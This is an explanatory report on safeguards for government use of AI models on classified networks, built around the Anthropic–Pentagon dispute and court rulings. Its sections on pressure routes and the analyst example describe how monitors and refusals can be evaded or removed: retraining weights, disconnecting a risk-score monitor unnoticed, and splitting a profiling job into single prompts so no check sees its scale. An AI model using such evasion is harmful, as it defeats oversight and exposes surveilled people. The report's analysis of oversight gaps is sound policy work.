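# Technical Safeguards on a Government's Use of AI Models to Which It Has Privileged Access

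## What privileged government access is, and what a safeguard has to withstand

Government agencies in the United States now run some of the most capable commercial AI models on secret networks. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their systems on its classified networks, which are closed to outsiders and usually to the companies as well. Agencies often have privileged access to these models, meaning that they get them with fewer restrictions than the public does, before public release, or as a copy on their own machines. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for people inside AI companies, who may work with versions of a model that have different safeguards from the versions customers get, but it also applies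 to governments. Technical safeguards on such access are the software, hardware and record-keeping that limit what an agency can do with a model or leave evidence of what it did.

Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency is using an AI model on a classified network. The agency has bought phone locations, browsing histories and social media posts from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. The analyst asks the model to read all of it, identify everyone who seems likely to join a protest against immigration raids, and write a profile of each person covering where they live, whom they meet and what they believe. The model returns profiles of several thousand people. A safeguard would need to let someone detect this use, stop it, or prove a year later that it happened.

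The agency is the operator, the government body that runs the model and decides what to use it for. The company that trained and delivered the model is the supplier. It delivers a very large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model and also retrain it. The model might decline the analyst's request because of how the supplier trained or instructed it, which is called a refusal. A classifier, a second and smaller model that scores requests or answers for forbidden use, might flag or block the job. The system may also keep a usage log, which records who asked the model for what, when, and under what authority.

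On a closed network, the supplier may be unable to help detect or stop misuse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, told a federal appeals court in 2026 that it has no "kill switch" and cannot see how the Pentagon uses its technology once deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since the government was accusing it of meddling in military operations. But if the description is right, the only people who could catch the analyst work for the same agency. The several thousand people in the profiles would probably never learn that the profiles exist.

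### Three kinds of privileged access

Some agencies get a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic built a line of models called Claude Gov for U.S. national security customers. It says that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and that they went through the same safety testing as its other models. The change makes sense because people who work only with classified documents cannot use a model that refuses to process them. But refusals are the one safeguard that stays in the model wherever it is deployed, and Anthropic has already loosened them in response to customers' requests. Outsiders cannot check how far, because only people who work in classified environments can use the models.

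Early access means the government gets a model before others do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within 60 days. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability in cyber operations. The order states that it does not create a compulsory licence. It makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not spell them out. Most of these protect the developer's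 secrets. The order mentions no usage log and no outside overseer, meaning a body such as a court or legislative committee that reviews use and does not answer to the operator. During the early-access period, outside researchers have no version of the model to test, so they cannot determine what it can do or what it will refuse.

An operator may also run a copy of the model on its own machines. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model as a shared resource for the U.S. nuclear weapons laboratories. The announcement leaves open whether laboratory staff can copy or retrain the weights. That detail matters most for safeguards, because an operator with access to the weights can change what the supplier built into the model, while one that can only send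 requests has to accept it.

A single agency may get a model before everyone else, in a version that refuses fewer requests, and also run it on hardware that the supplier cannot access.

### Why ordinary security does not fit

Computer security normally starts by separating people who may use a system from people who may not. Passwords and encryption keep strangers out, and an administrator whom the owner trusts reads the logs. But a government analyst is already an authorised user, with a clearance, a valid login, an assignment and perhaps a memo in which the agency's lawyers call the job legal. The agency may own the machines, employ the administrator and decide which records are secret. The same government may also set the budget of the inspectors who would investigate the agency.

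How serious this is depends on who wants the misuse. A rogue employee who looks up a former spouse has to hide it from their employer. The employer operates the system and wants to catch them, so an accurate usage log and a supervisor who reads it will deal with much of this misuse. An agency that exceeds its authority is a harder case. Its supervisors may have approved the practice or stopped noticing it, as happened with the FBI's improper searches of intercepted communications, so someone outside the agency has to see the log. A political leadership that wants the abuse is the hardest case. It can give orders to the analyst, the administrator and the lawyers who interpret the rules, and it may also appoint some of the inspectors.

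The US Army's CONUS Intel program during the Vietnam War falls somewhere between agency overreach and abuse from the top. It watched and infiltrated civil rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's groups. Just Security reports that it used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. Any of those agents might have balked or talked to a reporter. A model that reads and summarises by itself could let a few analysts do the same work, which would remove most of the people who could have objected. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds that many of the old protections rested on the high cost of following anybody, and that this cost is falling.

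Just Security treats the danger as current. It cites the Trump administration's readiness to use government powers against opponents, and terrorism designations of foreign groups that could let intelligence agencies target American organisations with thin foreign ties. Planning around a hostile leadership makes sense even if that reading of the administration is wrong, because a logging system that an agency installs now will still be running under future leaders.

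### The gap around purchased data

The analyst's request may well be legal. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution restricts government searches, but courts traditionally held that it did not cover records held by a third party such as a bank or a phone company. The Supreme Court made an exception for location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026, the Court extended that reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief trace can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Both rulings concern data the government compels a company to hand over. Agencies take the position that neither applies when they pay, so an agency can buy from a broker the kind of record it would need a judge's approval to demand.

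The known purchases are large. Just Security collects press reports that U.S. Special Operations Command bought location data drawn from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. EPIC (2023), a privacy organisation, used a records request to obtain a report by advisers to the Director of National Intelligence. The report found that the intelligence agencies did not know how much commercial data they were collecting or what they were doing with it. It also calls such data "more revealing, available on more people (in bulk)" and harder to avoid than older kinds of public information (quoted in Chin, 2023).

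In September 2026 the intelligence agencies published a first report on their data purchases, with figures on how much sensitive data they acquire. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House 219 to 199 in 2024, but the Senate never took it up.

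Older analysis tools joined datasets by matching identifiers, such as a name or telephone number that appeared in both. Language models can assemble profiles from raw text. Researchers have used them to match pseudonymous accounts to real people by the substance and style of what they wrote, and to infer political views from text that never states them. Guariglia gives the example of a model that infers somebody's tie to a particular mosque from their visits to its website, reactions to its posts, and phone location during services, none of which shows much on its own. The profiles can also be wrong. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 percent, and a person on a secret list has little chance to correct an error.

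This is why the contract term "all lawful uses", which lets the operator use a model for anything the law permits, settles less than it appears to. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that no further restriction is needed because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But according to Just Security, the Pentagon does not count its bulk purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, so a supplier and an operator can both promise not to conduct such surveillance yet disagree about what the promise covers. A 2024 policy framework for commercial data does little to resolve this, because it lets each agency decide what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' information. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a floor and adds that a company's red lines, the uses it says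 it will not allow, matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them.

U.S. surveillance law protects other people even less than it protects "U.S. persons", roughly citizens and permanent residents. Irion (2026), in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, notes that the law expressly authorises intercepting foreigners' communications abroad. A classifier that looks only for Americans' data would allow the same profiling job if the several thousand people lived in Lyon.

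### Five routes of pressure

A government that wants a safeguard gone has five ways to go about it, and most of them can be perfectly legal.

1. It can order the supplier to comply. According to Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, written by Anthropic's chief executive, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force the removal of the company's limits. Any safeguard that the supplier is able to lift is open to this.

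2. It can replace the supplier. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon signed with eight other companies. A restriction that only one supplier insists on lasts as long as the operator has nowhere else to go.

3. It can modify the copy it holds. Retraining the weights can weaken refusals. Classifiers and logging are usually separate programs around the model, and an administrator can remove those without touching the weights. This takes skilled staff and access to the files, but nobody's consent.

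4. It can hide the use behind secrecy. The safeguard may then work exactly as designed while nobody who would act on its warnings hears them. Even the early-access framework of 2026, which is only a set of arrangements with companies, went this way. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported on August 3 that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on September 10.

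5. It can change the rule or the overseer. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded a 2024 memorandum from President Biden on AI in national security, along with the safeguards framework attached to it. The replacement says that use must respect civil liberties and privacy law, and gives no detail on how. An administration can also cut an inspector's budget or appoint a friendlier one.

These routes differ in how visible they are to the public. A supplier under government orders can go to court or to the press, as Anthropic did, and replacing a supplier requires public contracts, but the public would not see a model being retrained on a closed network. A limit is also harder to remove from a statute, which Congress must vote to repeal, than from a presidential memorandum, which can be rescinded with a signature. Because the government can choose among these routes, blocking one may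 only lead it to use another. Irion expects contractual limits to fail and thinks that only restraints built into the model itself would be a reliable deterrent. Such restraints are a reasonable answer to an operator that ignores its contract, but they are weak against one that holds the weights and can remove them by retraining the model.

### Three questions to ask of a safeguard

Moving a classifier from the supplier's servers to a sealed government network transfers control of it from the supplier to the operator's administrators, even if its code stays the same.

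If the analyst requests several thousand profiles at once, a classifier can easily detect it. If a script sends the names one at a time, each request looks like a routine background check, and only something that counts across requests, such as a usage log, would show the scale. Neither the classifier nor the log necessarily shows where the data came from, or what the agency did with the profiles after the analyst copied them into another system.

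Someone has to be able to notice when a safeguard is switched off. This is easy to overlook because a disabled safeguard often looks the same as one that has found nothing to report. An outside reviewer who receives no alerts for a month cannot tell whether the analysts behaved or an administrator disconnected the classifier, unless the reviewer also gets a regular signal that the classifier is still running.

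## Claude on Pentagon networks: limits in a contract that the company could not enforce

Anthropic's Claude models reached U.S. intelligence and defence agencies in November 2024 through the data-analysis firm Palantir and the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among their uses. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. An analyst who used Claude Gov to profile several thousand likely protesters would, on an ordinary reading, break the surveillance limit, but Anthropic had no technical means to detect or stop this.

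These details are public because Anthropic sued after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The fullest account is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27, which sets out the undisputed facts. Much of that account comes from Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not contradict, and nobody inspected the systems for the court. However, the government controls those systems, and showing that Anthropic could get into them would have helped its case.

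### How a model gets onto a classified network

Anthropic trains a model and delivers it to the department or to one of the department's main contractors. The cloud provider and the department then test the model's security and evaluate its behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback. Once the department approves the model, department staff use it through a partner's platform.

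The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance allows the company to support classified projects, but does not let it see what its customers do. Some of its engineers also have clearances. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the federal appeals court in Washington on April 22, these engineers could work on a deployed model only if the department gave them access and oversaw their work.

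The usage policy applies to the department only indirectly, because the companies that agreed to it were the department's platform partners. If an agency broke the policy, Anthropic would presumably complain first to a contractor that depends on that agency for business.

### What remained of the three layers of protection

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that run while the model is in use, and a usage policy. Claude Gov retains part of each, but only the training can affect what the model does.

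Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions more reliably. According to the D.C. Circuit's September 25 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), this includes disabling help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and training Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". Those principles bear directly on the analyst's request. But Claude Gov refuses less with classified material, and the company said in its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, that it had never tested Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could therefore hope that the model would refuse such a job, but it apparently had not measured how often it would.

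The safeguards that run during use changed the most. In the commercial product, they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score and records it. The monitor cannot block a prompt or alter the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. According to Anthropic's brief, the company also cannot operate or access any classifiers or probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) on the deployed system. The court's order describes the monitor without specifying which risks the scores measure.

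The usage policy also became looser. By January 2026 the government version permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the federal district court for the Northern District of California describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technology to enforce.

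### Control before delivery and after it

Using a delivered model does not change its weights, so Claude does not learn from the analyst's prompts or drift over time. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one and replace the old one entirely, whereas a software company can usually patch a single function of a program. The cloud provider and the department test the replacement as they tested the original, so Anthropic cannot slip a change into a model that is already running.

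Before delivery, Anthropic chooses how to train the model and what to make it refuse, and it can decide not to supply the model at all. After delivery, it cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its remaining leverage is that it can withhold the next model. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. Without them, the department would be left with an ageing model, a real disadvantage when better models appear every few months, but it could still use that model to produce the profiles.

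The government disputed that Anthropic had so little control over its models. In its April order, the appeals court had asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect the models before or after delivery. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations for the department, submitted a declaration that listed ways Anthropic could do both and mentioned the cleared engineers. Anthropic answered that those engineers would be working for the department. By August, in the California case, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models.

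The argument then turned to what Anthropic might build into a model beforehand. In a filing quoted by Law & Crime, Anthropic said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fallen back on a new "true concern", that the company would secretly encode limits the department's tests might miss. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about the kill switch, because the government was still left with an "unpredictable" model. His September opinion for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation before the court, relying partly on the restrictions that Anthropic encodes in Claude and on occasions when they had stopped tasks for government users.

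The worry about testing has some basis, because tests cover only a sample of prompts and a model may behave differently on others. But this is true of every large language model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. The same weakness affects Anthropic's safeguards, because the company cannot be sure from its own tests that a trained refusal will hold however an analyst phrases the job.

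### What would happen to the analyst's request

The analyst sends the request through the partner's platform on the classified network. The monitor gives the prompt a risk score and records it. If Claude's training leads it to refuse, the analyst can rephrase the request and try again. Otherwise Claude returns the profiles, no matter how high the score is, because the monitor cannot intervene.

The monitor could miss the job if a script split it into one prompt per person, since nothing in the court's description suggests that the monitor adds up scores across prompts. A score also would not show what legal authority the analyst relied on. The platform may keep its own log of users and prompts, which would show the scale of the work, but the department or its contractor would hold that log too.

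The order does not specify who reads the scores, or whether anyone must. Anthropic cannot read them, so only the department's staff and perhaps the contractor's can. This may be enough to catch a rogue employee, if someone checks the scores. But if the agency's lawyers have approved the protest profiles, the supervisor learns nothing new from a high score.

The breach would probably become known only if a person disclosed it. An official might object, an inspector might ask for the records, or a contractor's employee might mention the work to Anthropic. The information would be classified, so most of these people would risk their jobs or prosecution by sharing it outside approved channels.

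According to the court record, an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to one of the department's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the comment concerned law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode in his memorandum supporting the designation, as further evidence of a "hostile posture". A supplier that hears a rumour of misuse now has reason to think that it could lose the customer by asking about it.

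Even good evidence might not settle the matter, because the Pentagon reads "mass domestic surveillance" narrowly and could admit to every profile while still denying that it had broken the contract. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Such a rule would have relied on the department to report its own plans.

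### Why Anthropic stressed that it has no "kill switch"

The government claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. A government filing quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military* (2026) warns that the company "could attempt to disable its technology" before or during operations. The claim mattered legally because the statute at issue in the appeals court defines a supply-chain risk as a risk that somebody will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system to spy on it, disrupt it or deny its use. A company that cannot access the system after delivery would have difficulty doing any of this.

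In an early declaration for Anthropic, quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Thiyagu Ramasamy wrote that the company has no back door or remote "kill switch" and that its staff cannot log into a department system. The April brief said the company had no access, visibility or control after delivery, and called this the "one critical fact" that ruled out the government's theory of an "operational veto".

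The surveillance limit therefore depended on the department keeping its word. In its brief, Anthropic describes the usage policy as "just a contractual limitation" and says that it cannot enforce the policy in the department's deployments. Yet Anthropic had also told the department that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and it called its usage limits essential. It was relying on a promise to cover a gap in the law on surveillance of Americans, and it had no way to check whether the department kept that promise.

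A promise of this kind can still have some effect. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official who is uneasy about an order can point to a written prohibition. The department also worked hard to remove the clause, which suggests that the clause had some effect, though the department had other reasons to object. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and he could have opposed the clause on that principle even if he expected never to break it.

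The brief says that Anthropic lacks access "under existing arrangements". A different arrangement could have sent the risk scores to the company or let it block certain requests. That would have made the surveillance limit easier to enforce, but it would also have strengthened the government's claim that Anthropic could interfere with military operations, when the company's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could not.

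### Applying the five routes of pressure

Ordering Anthropic to comply would change little on the networks where Claude already runs, because the company has no control there. An order would affect the contract and the next model, which the government could try to make Anthropic train to refuse fewer requests.

Replacing Anthropic is easier because the delivered copy keeps working without the company's cooperation. When Hegseth announced on February 27 that the department would cut ties, he also said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months while the military moved to another supplier.

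Changes to the system would be hard to detect from outside. If an administrator disconnected the monitor, Claude's answers would stay the same, and Anthropic would not notice because it never receives the monitor's scores. It is less clear whether the department could also weaken Claude's refusals by retraining the model. The court found that Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but it did not find the same of the department or its contractors.

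The department can hide the use without extra effort because the supplier already has no access to the classified network. The system also sends no regular reports to a court or congressional committee, so the department would have none to suppress.

In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that all of the department's contracts for AI services include a term allowing "any lawful use". Because the surveillance limit existed only in a private agreement, the department could demand its removal without a vote in Congress or a judge's approval. But removing it required Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic refused.

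## The blacklisting of Anthropic: how the government answered a supplier's limits

Anthropic could not enforce its two remaining limits, but the Pentagon still wanted them removed from the contract. Between autumn 2025 and March 2026, officials bargained with the company, threatened it and then tried to cut it off from the whole federal government.

### From a contract demand to an ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, the department was discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, when it told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

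From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei based his argument mainly on what his company knew about the model. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that an analyst using it for domestic surveillance might collect more information about Americans than intended. On January 15 he told Michael that the proposed limits were based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not questioning the military's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

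Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum of January 9 made the demand on one company a rule for all of them. In the section containing the rule, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". After that, any exception for Anthropic would have gone against the secretary's instruction.

The dispute also became public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

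On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. By Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not describe its models as unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This contradicted the first threat, because it would treat Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a supply-chain risk.

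Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

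Other agencies acted within days, including several with no part in warfare. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, the director of the housing finance regulator announced that the agency was ending all use, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The formal justification came after the announcement. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the risk assessment, which the department's rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence. His four-page memorandum was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. On March 3 Hegseth made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's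 products within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington on March 9. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and one of the designations on March 26. According to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026), the administration then removed the labels and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. But on April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the military's AI purchases during a war.

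### Which pressure worked

| Form of pressure | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering the supplier to comply | Threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but did not invoke it | Anthropic refused |
| Changing the rule | Required "any lawful use" terms in all of the department's AI contracts | Anthropic would not sign |
| Replacing the supplier | Announced a six-month transition in February and agreements with eight other companies in May | The department gained other models for its classified networks |
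| Punishing the supplier | Imposed a government-wide ban, a contractor boycott and two designations | Courts blocked all but one designation |
| Modifying its copy of the model, or hiding the use | Nothing in the court record shows that it did either | Unknown |

The government got more concessions from Anthropic by negotiating than by threatening it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the contract talks but kept the remaining two after Hegseth's ultimatum.

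The department was able to replace Anthropic because it did not need the company's consent. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, with some safeguards attached, within hours of the break, and by May the department had eight other companies to draw on. However, the government still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence. According to news reports in the court record, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy it. A supplier with a clearly better model keeps some bargaining power, at least until its rivals catch up.

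The punishment did not change Anthropic's terms, but it showed other suppliers what a refusal could cost. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company to raise concerns about the government's actions. One partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

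The measures legally restricted much less than Hegseth's post implied. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, reports that the Justice Department conceded that the designation Judge Lin was reviewing still let contractors use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a tool to write software for a national security system. But companies that depend on Pentagon contracts may avoid a supplier even when the law does not require it. After the appeals court ruled in September, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

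### Two rulings under two statutes

The designations rest on laws that define a supply-chain risk differently. The California case concerned a 2010 provision, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. The appeals case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose definition covers "any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under the 2018 law.

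| Question | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 (2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | The president's ban, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, because the law targets covert sabotage and Anthropic stated its limits openly | Yes, because Anthropic shapes what Claude will do, whatever its motive |
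| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Could notice come afterwards? | No, because the government showed no urgency | Yes, because the department needed to move quickly |
| Did the department have to try milder measures? | Yes, and the record shows no sign that it considered any | It could make a clean break without examining every use of Claude |

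The different definitions explain much of the disagreement. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news account that quotes the opinion at length.

The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's control over Claude. The Northern District of California relied on the fact that Anthropic has no backdoor and that the department tests new models itself, whereas the appeals court gave more weight to what Anthropic does before delivery. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the court wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court described the department's position fairly, since rejecting new versions would leave it with an ageing model.

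The D.C. Circuit also counted Claude's past refusals of government tasks against Anthropic, treating them as evidence that the company's limits could interfere with government work. Judge Lin's order describes one episode from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw this as a service problem that had been handled properly.

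The appeals court's other ground was uncertainty about whether Claude would perform when needed. That uncertainty came from the Anthropic executive's comment about a military operation. Press reports in the record, cited by Bot Mutiny, identify the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, but the court held that the episode had left the department unsure whether the contract allowed the use and whether Claude would work as intended.

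The two courts applied the same First Amendment to many of the same events but differed on motive, so the difference between the two statutes cannot explain their disagreement. Judge Lin relied on Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and on Michael's complaint that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeals court agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech but found that it did not cause the exclusion. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the appeals court, since he offered to leave Anthropic alone if it signed. But a contract dispute does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth announced a boycott that the government later conceded had no legal basis. Officials probably wanted both to remove the contract term and to make an example of the company.

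### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson would have read the 2018 law more narrowly. The law lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she interpreted the word in light of those terms. On her reading, a supplier manipulates a product only when it acts subversively and deceptively, so the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

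Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words about the law show that it had other threats in mind.

The majority's reading still has some support in the text. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert", so Congress seems to have wanted the 2018 law to cover more than the older one. It is less clear that Congress wanted it to cover a restriction the customer knew about from the start.

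### When a built-in limit becomes a supply-chain risk

The court wrote in its September ruling that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Suppose Anthropic trains Claude to decline when an analyst asks it to profile several thousand likely protesters. Anthropic has then designed the product to prevent a use the customer wants. Under the ruling, this can be a supply-chain risk even if Anthropic disclosed the refusal in advance and had good reasons for it.

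The ruling allows the department to exclude such a model but does not require it to. Commercial models commonly refuse some requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and the department still buys them. A refusal becomes a legal problem for the supplier when the secretary objects to it. He must state in writing that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, but the court deferred heavily to his judgment on both points. Trained refusals are therefore especially weak against leaders who want to misuse the model, because the official who wants a refusal removed can also declare it a risk.

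Other safeguards would probably fare differently, although the court did not rule on them:

- A classifier that blocks requests denies the customer a function, much as a trained refusal does.
- A usage log that sends prompts to the supplier blocks nothing. But the 2018 law also covers the risk that someone may "extract data" or use a product to "surveil", so the government could attack the log on those grounds.
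- A usage log that stays on government machines, and that a judge or inspector can read, avoids both problems because the supplier neither blocks the work nor sees it.
- A restriction that Congress requires would be hard to describe as manipulation by the supplier.

The ruling therefore gives suppliers a reason to prefer safeguards that record use over ones that block it, and to want someone else to impose them. It also weakens Irion's argument that restraints should be built into the model because contracts will fail. Such restraints may be harder to ignore than a contract term, but they give the government stronger grounds to exclude the supplier.

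Other contractors may also have reason to worry, because the majority's reasoning is not limited to AI and many software products have restrictions that a customer might dislike. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the appeal, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and creates more uncertainty for contractors.

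### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The government has a serious argument even if Anthropic is acting in good faith. A commander planning a raid needs tools that behave predictably. If a model may refuse a task halfway through an operation, a less capable model that always responds could be better. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude that "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

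The other part of the argument is about authority. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. Voters, who can replace a president, have no say over who runs Anthropic. On this argument, a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to important technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

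The department also saw no need for the surveillance limit. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limit mainly gave a private company a say in borderline cases, but those could include the protest profiles, because the department interprets "mass surveillance" narrowly.

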